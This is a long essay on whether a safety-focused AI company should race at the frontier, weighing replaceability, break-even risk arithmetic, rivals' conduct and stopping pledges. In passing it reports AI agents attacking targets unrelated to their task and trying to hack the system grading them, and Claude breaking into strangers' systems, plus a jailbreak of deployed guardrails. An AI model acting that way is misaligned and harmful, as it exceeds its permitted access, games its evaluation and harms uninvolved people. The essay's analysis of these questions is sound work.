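Replaceability is the claim that if one actor declines to do something, another will do it anyway, so declining changes little. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a case that has shaped most later discussion. George is a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the research will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

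If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. Williams disagreed. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, rather than what others do, and that requiring George to drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans change which choice has the best outcome is an attack on his integrity.

The story fits an engineer considering a job better than a founder considering a company. The laboratory has one vacancy, so if George fills it, the zealot stays out. A founder who opens a new lab doesn't displace anyone. The reckless rival keeps his staff, money and computers, and now has one more competitor to outrun. So even someone who thinks George should take the job can consistently oppose founding another AI company. A new lab does take some scarce engineers and customers from the others, as a founder might reply, but it also attracts investors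 and recruits who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

Joe Rogero, who advises people against working at frontier labs, breaks an engineer's argument for joining one, "better me than the alternative", into three assumptions. The engineer must be no better at advancing AI's capabilities than whoever would otherwise get the job, must do more for safety than that person would, and must have nothing more useful to do elsewhere. Rogero grants that the first assumption may well hold, though he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on it. He doubts that a newcomer could do much to steer a lab from inside, and he thinks it is plainly a mistake to dismiss policy work as hopeless.

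Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" distinguishes replaceability from another excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. Later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers still go hungry, though no single bandit has made a difference that any of them could notice. Glover concludes that someone who contributes a hundredth of a harm is responsible for a hundredth of it, even if nobody could perceive that part alone.

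An AI company may be right that it brings powerful systems forward by only five weeks. But if this is true of ten companies, together they bring those systems forward by almost a year. Under Glover's principle, each company has to count its five weeks as a harm rather than round them down to zero.

One might go further and ask each company to follow the policy it would want every company to follow, which would presumably be to stay out of the race. Carlsmith replies that some developers plan to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a careful company's restraint isn't part of any common policy with them. This reply works for those developers, but it is weaker for developers whose leaders say they would slow down if the others did. By September 2026, the heads of several leading labs had said so.

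Some critics would reject this kind of calculation entirely. They think it is wrong to race toward something that could kill everyone, even for the competitor most likely to slow down, just as it is wrong to murder one person because a gunman promises to spare two in return. Their opponents answer that when extinction is possible, only the probabilities should count. The critics reply that following fixed moral rules often leads to better consequences than calculating, because such calculations are easy to get wrong.

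### How much the developer's care matters

A careful company's lead is worth having only if its care makes catastrophe much less likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

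Almost everyone accepts that care matters to some degree, but they disagree about whether the most careful company is careful enough for the difference to count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but thinks that neither it nor anyone else has an adequate plan. He describes the best available plan as either getting lucky, if the problem turns out to be easy, or having weaker AI systems solve it quickly under commercial and political pressure.

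A supporter can reply that a company needs only to be better than its rivals, not good enough in absolute terms, because a safer leader helps even if every company is moving too fast. But how much it helps depends on how difficult safety turns out to be. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if safety is easy, much less depends on what the company does, because catastrophe is unlikely anyway. If safety is practically impossible, better methods don't help either, and the company's role is to gather evidence of this and warn others. Better methods therefore matter most when the problem is hard but soluble. Near the pessimistic end, the difference that matters between developers is whether one of them would stop.

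The incident that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace involved a swarm of OpenAI's agents. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the software platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. A supporter could cite this as proof that developers differ. Amodei instead wrote that similar though less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. The difference in severity is some evidence that developers differ in degree, but a company can have fewer or milder accidents for many reasons besides greater care.

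### Whether influence requires a place at the frontier

In 2023 Anthropic gave further reasons for needing frontier models, besides studying dangers and testing methods that only appear at large scale. It said that researchers have to see how safety methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce compelling evidence of it. It also thought safety research accomplishes little unless some organisation knows how to build the results into real products quickly.

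Amodei has since argued, in his September essay, that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, researchers who stay well behind the frontier will always be studying models too different from the ones they need to understand.

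But researchers can study a frontier model without owning one. In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, and called on governments to require other companies to do the same. If that became normal, an independent institute could do much of the work that Anthropic once gave as a major reason for existing. A defender could answer that evaluators don't choose which models to train, and that voluntary access depends on at least one leading company being willing to grant it. The research argument then mainly supports having some cooperative company at the frontier, and a law could require that cooperation.

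The other kind of influence is over rivals. Matuschak, in the note *Anthropic*, complained that the company's 2023 essay did not discuss how its actions would affect other labs, or why they would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's November essay partly answers this. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects with customers and the press, and this is what he means by a race to the top.

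This mechanism is plausible and more specific than most accounts of how companies lead by example, but the evidence for it is one interested party's recollection. Mowshowitz suggests that it could also mislead rivals about what recruits care about, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for. The mechanism best explains the spread of practices that are easy to adopt or popular with engineers, since under it a rival has little reason to copy a practice that would make it lose its lead.

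The mechanism also doesn't require a company to be ahead. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent when a company is behind, just less powerfully. Mowshowitz picks up this point and argues that a company could have the same kind of influence from second place or a tie for first. So the argument from influence, like the argument from research, supports being among the leaders more than it supports being ahead.

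### The harm of adding a racer

Amodei says a leader can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still believes that a company run on Anthropic's principles can leave overall risk lower than if it didn't exist, and that Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

Carlsmith tentatively agrees that Anthropic is net positive in expectation, because he thinks it is unusually likely to do things that frontier companies are well placed to do, such as publishing research on alarming behaviour in models, setting good norms and supporting the right regulations. He also feels worse about the present AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He cautions that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he distrusts any story in which the company's good influence depends on actions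 that would cripple it commercially. He doesn't think the company's overall effect settles whether he should work there, since a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall.

Carlsmith's own caution points to a weakness in his thought experiment. Removing Anthropic from the world of 2025 leaves OpenAI and Google just as advanced as before. The right comparison is with a world in which Anthropic never existed, where its competitors might have moved more slowly and its researchers might have spent years at universities, at rival labs or in government. His feelings about the present landscape are weak evidence about that world.

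Ellen's answer is a firm no. He argues that Anthropic's founders twice shortened the time available, first by scaling up GPT at OpenAI and then by starting a company that competed on capabilities, and that nothing they did later could make up for it. He grants that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but thinks "less reckless" is the wrong standard. He also argues that each new safety-minded lab draws on the same community for money and talent and comes under the same pressures as the last.

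Rogero adds that safety work can speed up the race. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots much easier to sell. Anthropic defended it in 2023 as real safety research that later methods depended on. Both views can be correct, in which case developers can't get the safety benefit of this work without also speeding up the race.

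According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic races toward superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, and this induces its rivals to join both races. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each race changes the risk.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows what a supporter has to believe. All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if a careful company is the first to build very powerful AI and 30% if anyone else is. If the careful company stays out, someone else will be first and the risk is 30%. If it enters, it has a 25% chance of being first, and the risk becomes

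0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%.

Entry therefore lowers the risk by 3.75 percentage points, before counting any harm from faster racing. This is much less than the 15-point gap in "15% with us and 30% with them" because the company will probably not be first. Entry helps overall only if the extra competition adds less than 3.75 points to the risk.

In general, the most harm from racing that entry can cause while still breaking even is

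(chance of being first) × (risk if another is first − risk if the company is first).

The result is sensitive to each of the three inputs:

| Change from the example | Break-even harm from racing |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.75 points |
| Chance of being first is 10%, not 25% | 1.5 points |
| Chance of being first is 50% | 7.5 points |
| The company's own risk is 25%, not 15% | 1.25 points |
| The company's own risk is 5% | 6.25 points |
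| Rivals' risk is 20%, not 30% | 1.25 points |
| Rivals' risk is 50% | 8.75 points |
| The company is no safer than its rivals | 0 points |

The harm may be easier to think of as lost time. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Suppose two more years would halve the risk from 30% to 15%, or 7.5 points a year. Then 3.75 points correspond to six months, and a company that brings powerful AI forward by more than six months does more harm than good.

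A defender can object that time in 2023 was nearly useless for safety research, as Amodei thinks, so a company that sped up the field then did little damage. This depends on how the company sped it up. If it merely brought every stage forward, researchers have as long with each generation of models as they would otherwise have had, though governments and the public have less time to prepare. If competition also makes companies rush the later stages, researchers lose some of the months that Amodei considers most valuable.

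The model leaves out some things that would help the company's case, including any benefit the company brings without being first. Yet the race to the top is supposed to make everyone safer. If the company's example lowered its rivals' risk from 30% to 25%, that would lower the overall risk by another 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points, as much as its chance of being first does. A company that had this effect and never came first would lower the risk by 5 points. If supporters believe what they say about influence, it should matter to them at least as much as winning does.

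Other omissions count against it. The model assumes that whoever builds advanced AI first determines the outcome, but a reckless rival might finish a few months later and cause the catastrophe anyway. If being first protected the world from later developers only half the time, the break-even figure would fall to about 1.9 points.

In the model, the company is also the only careful one. Suppose instead that three equally careful companies enter one after another, and that each gets a 25% chance of being first, taken from the companies already in the race in proportion to their chances. The first lowers the risk by 3.75 points, the second by about 2.8 and the third by about 2.1, because each new company takes more of its chance from others that are just as careful. If each also adds 2.5 points of risk by speeding up the race, the first two still lower the risk overall, the second only slightly,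 and the third raises it.

A founder can avoid this conclusion by deciding that the earlier companies have stopped being careful. If their risk goes back to 30%, the newcomer's benefit goes back to 3.75 points, and the same calculation can justify every new lab. The founder's distrust will sometimes be correct, but each time it is, the founder has another example of a careful lab that didn't stay careful, and should be less confident that the next one will.

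Much of the arithmetic also rests on the company's estimates of its own risk, its chance of being first, its influence over rivals and how much it speeds them up. The remaining input is how dangerous its competitors are, and a company is hardly a neutral judge of that either. Of these inputs, outsiders can best check who is ahead, by comparing released models.

Small errors add up if they all lean the same way. Suppose the company has judged itself only a little too favourably, and the true figures are 20% for its own risk, 27% for its rivals' and 20% for its chance of being first. The break-even harm is then 0.20 × 7 = 1.4 points, not much more than a third of what it thought. The errors could also lean the other way, for example if an anxious company exaggerated its own dangers. Anyone who makes such a calculation should give a range for each input and check whether the conclusion still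 holds at the unfavourable end.

### Whether the company will do as it promised

The argument so far assumes that a company at the front will be as careful as it promised. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would act as though safety might prove extremely hard unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It also said that if the evidence pointed to the worst case, it would sound the alarm so that institutions could prevent anyone from developing dangerous systems. Amodei repeated the core of this promise in November 2026, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

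Matuschak thought the 2023 essay left out the most important difficulty. He wrote that the founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself all face enormous incentives to accelerate, so a claim that they will resist needs a much longer justification. Karpf points out that by September 2026 the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Carlsmith shares part of the worry. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite its commercial momentum. Other critics ask what evidence would convince the company that it was in the pessimistic case, and say it has given no clear answer.

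Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is a partial reply. Lotz reported Amodei's statement that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, which Amodei calls a small first step. Both measures put Anthropic at a real disadvantage, and a company that cared only about winning would be less likely to adopt them. But it might still do so if it expected tougher laws and wanted to help write them. Berkowitz suggested in September that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The delay therefore supports the promise only modestly. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's longer record mixed, since the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term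 and sometimes doesn't.

The calculation can include doubt about whether the company will stay as careful as it promised. If there is a 60% chance that it will, and otherwise it turns out no safer than its rivals, the original benefit of 3.75 points falls to 0.6 × 3.75 = 2.25. This probability is the input that a company is least able to measure. Its leaders may know that they are sincere today, but the promise will matter most when stopping would mean losing the lead, and by then other people may be in charge.

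## Which observations could count against a company's case

Nobody can check whether a company will keep a promise to stop until the time comes. But AI companies have already made many smaller decisions in which caution conflicted with competitive advantage. For each decision, an outsider can ask how probable it would be if the safe-leader argument were right, and how probable if it were wrong.

A company's record could have three explanations. Its strategy may be working. The company may be sincere but do more harm by speeding up the race than good by its example. Or it may be behaving like an ordinary business, less careful than it claims and treating safety mainly as a selling point. The company's argument is wrong if either the second or third explanation is true.

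### Nine charges and nine sacrifices

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, was not satisfied with the company's answer. He used the occasion to ask what sort of company Anthropic is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the nine items on his list. In substance, they are:

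1. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips.
2. It has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends enormous amounts of computing power on speeding up its own AI research.
5. It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk.
6. It was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding on models it uses internally.
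7. It told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that a misconfiguration was to blame when Claude hacked strangers.
8. It remarked that "you can't do safety from second place", after the White House announced an accord on superintelligence.
9. Its draft bill would override much state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model.

Amodei replied at length on 21 October. He welcomed the scrutiny and agreed that some of the items were mistakes, but said many of the others were "consequences of Anthropic's basic theory of change". If one accepts that a company can pull its rivals towards better practices, and can do so far more effectively from the frontier, much of the list follows. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei called the first four items ordinary business that predated his September call for a slower pace, defended the fifth and sixth as necessary flexibility, and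 took responsibility for the last three.

He then listed nine things that Anthropic had done in the past year to its own disadvantage. It had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models and delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models. He had published his June policy essay. The company had clashed with the Defense Department, backed export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, published extensive reports on its models, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these choices "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

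### Growth that all three explanations predict

Anthropic confirmed its chip plans in early August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) put the company's computing contracts at $800 billion, more than Calvin's figure. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Downing reports that less than a third of that went to serving customers.

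A company would do all this whether it wanted to lead for safety's sake or only to win. The likelihood ratio for each of the first four items is therefore close to 1, and Amodei is right that they don't refute him. The four items are also barely independent, since a company that decides to stay at the frontier will need chips, contracts and faster research together.

But his reply also means that Anthropic's growth can't support the strategy if the strategy predicts the same growth as ordinary commercial ambition does. The four items are still relevant because they indicate how much Anthropic may be adding to the race, which is the harm that its good influence has to outweigh. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) bases its main charge on the same contrast between warning about self-improving AI and racing to build it.

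Later figures will be more informative, because they will postdate Amodei's call for a slower pace. If he meant it, Anthropic should at some point do research more slowly than it could. It has started by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and he has said that the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If the wait is still 14 days when models improve twice as fast, that would count against him, while a longer wait would count in his favour, provided that Anthropic doesn't make up the time elsewhere.

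### A letter, a remark and a draft bill

The items that Amodei conceded are better evidence than the ones he defended as business. Calvin's seventh item concerns incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of people unconnected to its task. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration explained them better than "misaligned goals" did. A bad configuration may well have been part of the cause. But this explanation also protected the claim in dispute, that Anthropic's methods produce well-behaved models, and the legislators who read it had little means of checking it. Anthropic's retreat from the letter counts somewhat in its favour, because a company that would accept no evidence against its methods would have been less likely to back down.

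The remark about second place is hard to reconcile with the footnote Amodei wrote a month after his reply to Calvin, where he said that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If safety were impossible from second place, any step that helped Anthropic get ahead would be a safety measure. Amodei's claim in the footnote is more modest, and evidence could test it, because it implies that a company's influence should weaken gradually as it falls behind.

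The bill matters because Amodei had proposed in June that government should have the power to block unsafe models. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and promised clearer protection for state powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible.

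A company that wanted strong outside limits would be less likely to circulate such a draft than one that wanted weak limits that looked respectable, though how much less likely is debatable. Cimino said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that didn't constrain state or federal regulation, and that the draft's risk thresholds came from California law. The draft still counts against the company, but I think only moderately, given those explanations.

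Amodei can fairly say that no company avoids all mistakes, but honest mistakes should sometimes suit a company's interests and sometimes go against them. The three he conceded all suited Anthropic's. If each had been equally likely to go either way, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all three doing so. Calvin was looking for mistakes of this kind, though, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. A fair sample would also include times when Anthropic was needlessly strict.

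### What a costly choice can and can't establish

Amodei's best example is the delayed release of the Mythos-class models. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it shared them with just a few partners, who used them for cyber defence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

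Suppose an observer starts out thinking each of the three explanations equally likely. She thinks a sincere company would hold back such a model with probability 0.5, whether or not its strategy worked, and that an ordinary business would do so with probability 0.2. (These figures are illustrative.) After learning of the delay, she should believe the following:

| Explanation | Belief before | Probability of the delay | Belief after |
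|---|---|---|---|
| The strategy works | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| The company means well but the strategy backfires | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| It is behaving like an ordinary business | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The delay makes her more confident that the strategy works, but only because it makes her less suspicious of the company's motives. It doesn't show whether a sincere company's presence at the frontier helps or harms. The main limitation of Amodei's list is that most of its nine items are evidence of sincerity, so a critic who already grants that Anthropic is sincere has little reason to change their mind.

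The delay is weaker evidence than it first appears, even of sincerity. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February. Keeping a model from customers costs a company revenue but doesn't stop it from using the model to build the next one. A developer that cared most about reaching self-improving AI could afford such a delay more easily than one that depended on selling each model as soon as it was ready. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so a legal or reputational disaster would have been expensive. The figure of 0.2 might reasonably be 0.3 or 0.4.

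In June Anthropic gave the public Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra guardrails, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. Within about a week, the Trump administration put export controls on both models after someone got around the guardrails, and Anthropic shut off access. Techdirt reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. If the four months had been enough to develop adequate safeguards, they probably would not have failed so quickly. But every developer has had trouble with such "jailbreaks", so the failure is stronger evidence against the safeguards than against the company's good faith.

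Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises the cynic's question of why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it fought a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. The article calls Anthropic's actions understandable and says the company stands out for how it justifies them. Anthropic could sensibly answer the cynic that one can favour government power to block models and still object to its arbitrary use. That answer is convincing only if the company can describe a block it would accept despite disagreeing with it.

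The February dispute with the Defense Department is harder to explain as a business decision. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that kill without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to cut the company off from military suppliers, which Techdirt regarded as an attempt to destroy it. Platformer argued that the law places so few limits on AI surveillance that, if Anthropic had given in, nothing would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to build the kind of system the company was founded to prevent. A principled stand can attract customers, but few businesses would quarrel with such a powerful customer just to attract others.

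This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a serious loss to keep a promise. But the promise concerned how other people use its models, and giving up a contract is different from giving up a place at the frontier, because the company's whole strategy depends on that place. The dispute is therefore some evidence that Anthropic would stop when it mattered, but weaker evidence than a refusal to train a model would be.

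Comparing the lengths of the two lists is not much use. A large company makes hundreds of notable decisions a year, so if one in ten is admirable and one in ten is shameful, a defender and a critic can each find nine examples, whichever of the three explanations is true. A better method would be to pick a type of decision in advance, such as how to handle a model that passed a danger threshold in 2026, and count what the company did each time.

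Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), written under the pen name So8res, he says that anyone who builds superintelligence on the grounds that others will do so anyway takes on a duty to do everything in their power to change those circumstances. Someone who joins the race reluctantly should therefore be unusually blunt about the danger. Soares complains that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. This counts against Amodei a little, but in the same month he publicly told his own industry to slow down, which he would have been less likely to do if he were only pretending to be reluctant.

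### When good news and bad news both favour going on

When tests find that a model is dangerous, an AI company can argue that careful people need to stay at the frontier to deal with the danger. When tests find that a model is safe, it can argue that its methods work and that it should carry on. Defending the same decision either way isn't always self-sealing reasoning, because a decision can be right whatever the tests find, even though no belief can become more probable whatever they find. For example, someone who has to travel to a funeral will go whether the forecast is for rain or sun.

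The break-even model has this feature. In the original example, the careful company's entry was worth up to six months of lost time. Now suppose researchers discover that AI is twice as dangerous as everyone thought, so that the risk rises from 15% to 30% if the careful company is first and from 30% to 60% if a rival is. With the same 25% chance of being first, entry lowers the risk by 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, twice as much as before. But time is also twice as valuable, because halving a 60% risk over two years is worth 15 points a year. The break-even point is still six months, and it would also be six months if AI turned out to be half as dangerous.

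So a company can continue after both kinds of news without reasoning badly, as long as it doesn't cite either as a reason to continue. News about the difference between itself and its rivals should change its mind. If it discovers that its own methods fail on more capable models, and the risks are 55% for the company and 60% for its rivals, its entry lowers the risk by only 1.25 points. The company then does more harm than good if it brings powerful AI forward by more than one month.

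This is why a company's own accidents deserve more attention than warnings about AI in general, and why the causes of those accidents matter. Claude's break-ins are evidence about Anthropic's care if they came from a careless configuration, and about its methods if they came from goals Claude had learned. Either cause would narrow the gap between Anthropic and its rivals, unless the rivals had a worse case of the same problem.

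OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the argument from danger in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026. He recalls a night in 2023 when early results from reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines much smarter than people. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI. He argues that powerful, aligned models could secure infrastructure, guard against rogue agents in real time and invent new protections.

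The argument may be correct, but it can easily become circular. When a company builds a more capable model for defence, it also strengthens the attacks that its next model must defend against, especially if rivals soon match it. Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, as Constantin noted. A company could cite that as a reason to build something stronger than Mythos, then do the same again a few months later. To avoid this, it would have to estimate how much of the new threat its own work had hastened.

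Pachocki wrote that the need for defence must not "become an excuse for recklessness", and called for voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). Amodei moved toward the same view over the summer, after concluding that AI had begun to advance drastically faster. In both cases, bad news changed how fast a leading company's scientist or chief executive wanted to proceed, which a fully self-sealing argument would not have allowed. Both still thought their own company should be at the frontier.

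### Rivals who copy and rivals who don't

The claim that a careful leader improves its rivals can be tested against how the rivals behave. An advocate who expects them to copy a practice should lose some confidence in the claim if they don't. In real cases, though, it is often unclear whether they copied anything.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. This order fits a race to the top, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* makes the general point that similar frameworks don't prove Anthropic's influence, because shared regulatory pressure could also explain them.

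The handling of Mythos is a slightly better example. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #164* that soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI gave a less capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a similar limited release. No law required this, and the timing suggests that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic. But any company with a model that finds security flaws has its own reasons to be careful about who gets it.

Both companies then paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) described them as competing to show which was more attuned to safety, without slowing so much that customers left. That is close to what Amodei calls a race to the top. But some people in the industry credited the pauses to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, whose signatories worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as well as Anthropic. Employees may be able to push their companies towards caution whichever company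 is ahead.

*What could be more topical on the EAF* reports that Anthropic had concealed non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and dropped them only after the public had criticised OpenAI for the same practice. If that is right, outside criticism of a rival raised Anthropic's standards, even though Anthropic was supposed to be raising the standards of other companies.

Rivals have not followed Anthropic on some of the items in Amodei's list that require the most sacrifice. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued to back them. OpenAI also made its own agreement with the Defense Department during Anthropic's dispute. It said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but Altman told his staff that they didn't get to weigh in on whether particular military strikes were good, according to a transcript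 that Techdirt quotes. These are failures of Anthropic's influence, and anyone who counts GPT-5.4-Cyber as a success has to count them too, even though they may also be, as an advocate might argue, the reason the world needs Anthropic in the lead.

Together, these cases support the claim that Anthropic has modestly influenced other companies' safety practices. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly critical essay, concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. The cases give weaker support to the claim that Anthropic had to be ahead to have this influence. Anthropic published its scaling policy when OpenAI had the best public model, and that policy is among the Anthropic practices with the most counterparts at other companies.

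A more decisive test would be whether rivals copy burdensome practices that no regulator is about to require and that Anthropic adopts well before anyone else. The 14-day wait is a good candidate. If leading rivals adopt something like it within a year without a law requiring it, supporters will have a much better case. If none does, supporters should become less confident in the strategy, whatever they conclude about the rivals.

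### Anthropic's scaling policy and the price of staying in

A stopping condition is an observation that an actor says in advance would make it pause, withdraw or give up its lead. It makes a claim hard to shield from contrary evidence, because other people can see when the condition has been met. The best-known attempt at one was Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

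Version 3 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic said that testing methods left a wide range of cases in which nobody could say clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had not followed with rules of their own, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards without the rest of the industry. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company instead promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

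These are serious reasons, and the last may be correct, but it could have been given just as easily in 2023. A pledge to pause alone is only worth making because competitors might not pause, so it can't be a surprise when they don't. A later version of the old policy did warn that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, so people who read it closely had notice. Others had taken the pledge as firm and based important decisions on it. Some critics who praise Anthropic for announcing the change openly still call it a broken promise.

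An advocate can explain the change as necessary to stay at the frontier, where the company does its good work, but this explanation would fit any weakening of any pledge. Unless the advocate names something that Anthropic would not give up to stay in the race, the change should count against the premise that the company will use its position as promised. Suppose a company that would eventually keep its word had a 40% chance of weakening this pledge, and a company that would not keep its word had an 80% chance. Someone who was 70% confident in the company should then lower that confidence to about 54%.

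Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, led the development of the new version. Before he joined the company, he wrote in *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) that the world would pause if it were all up to him. He was much less sure about a partial pause, in which some developers stop and others don't. That position is coherent, and it makes the new policy look less like a change of heart on his part. It also means that his condition for pausing depends largely on what other people do. A company that holds the same view should be working hard for an agreement under which everyone would stop, and outsiders can judge whether it is.

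The new policy keeps a stopping condition of a kind. According to Time, Anthropic promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Under this rule, the company in second place never has to stop, and the company in first place decides for itself whether the risk is large enough. A delay also achieves little if the lead is short, and CA23 estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use for safety work when it most needs one. The decision in November to postpone training the next model is at least the kind of delay the rule describes.

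### OpenAI's charter and its two-week pause

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Anyone who makes the safe-leader argument should support such a clause, because if the aim is for a careful developer to lead, a second careful developer should often help the first instead of racing it. The clause also guards against more and more careful labs starting up, each adding slightly less benefit than the last. It is hard to say that the promise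 still has any force. Amodei has forecast powerful AI within a year or two, and Anthropic had one of the most capable models in the world by late 2026, yet OpenAI was still competing with it. Perhaps OpenAI's leaders don't believe the forecast, don't think Anthropic is value-aligned, or no longer feel bound by the clause. These possibilities look the same from outside, because the Charter never specified who would judge whether a rival qualified.

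OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the clearest case so far of a stopping condition that worked. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped some of its AI development for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal policy had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model reached a "critical" level of capability, and that a model called Astra had reached it. A company that didn't take its policies seriously would probably have found a reason to classify Astra one level lower, so the pause is evidence that OpenAI will follow a rule it has written down.

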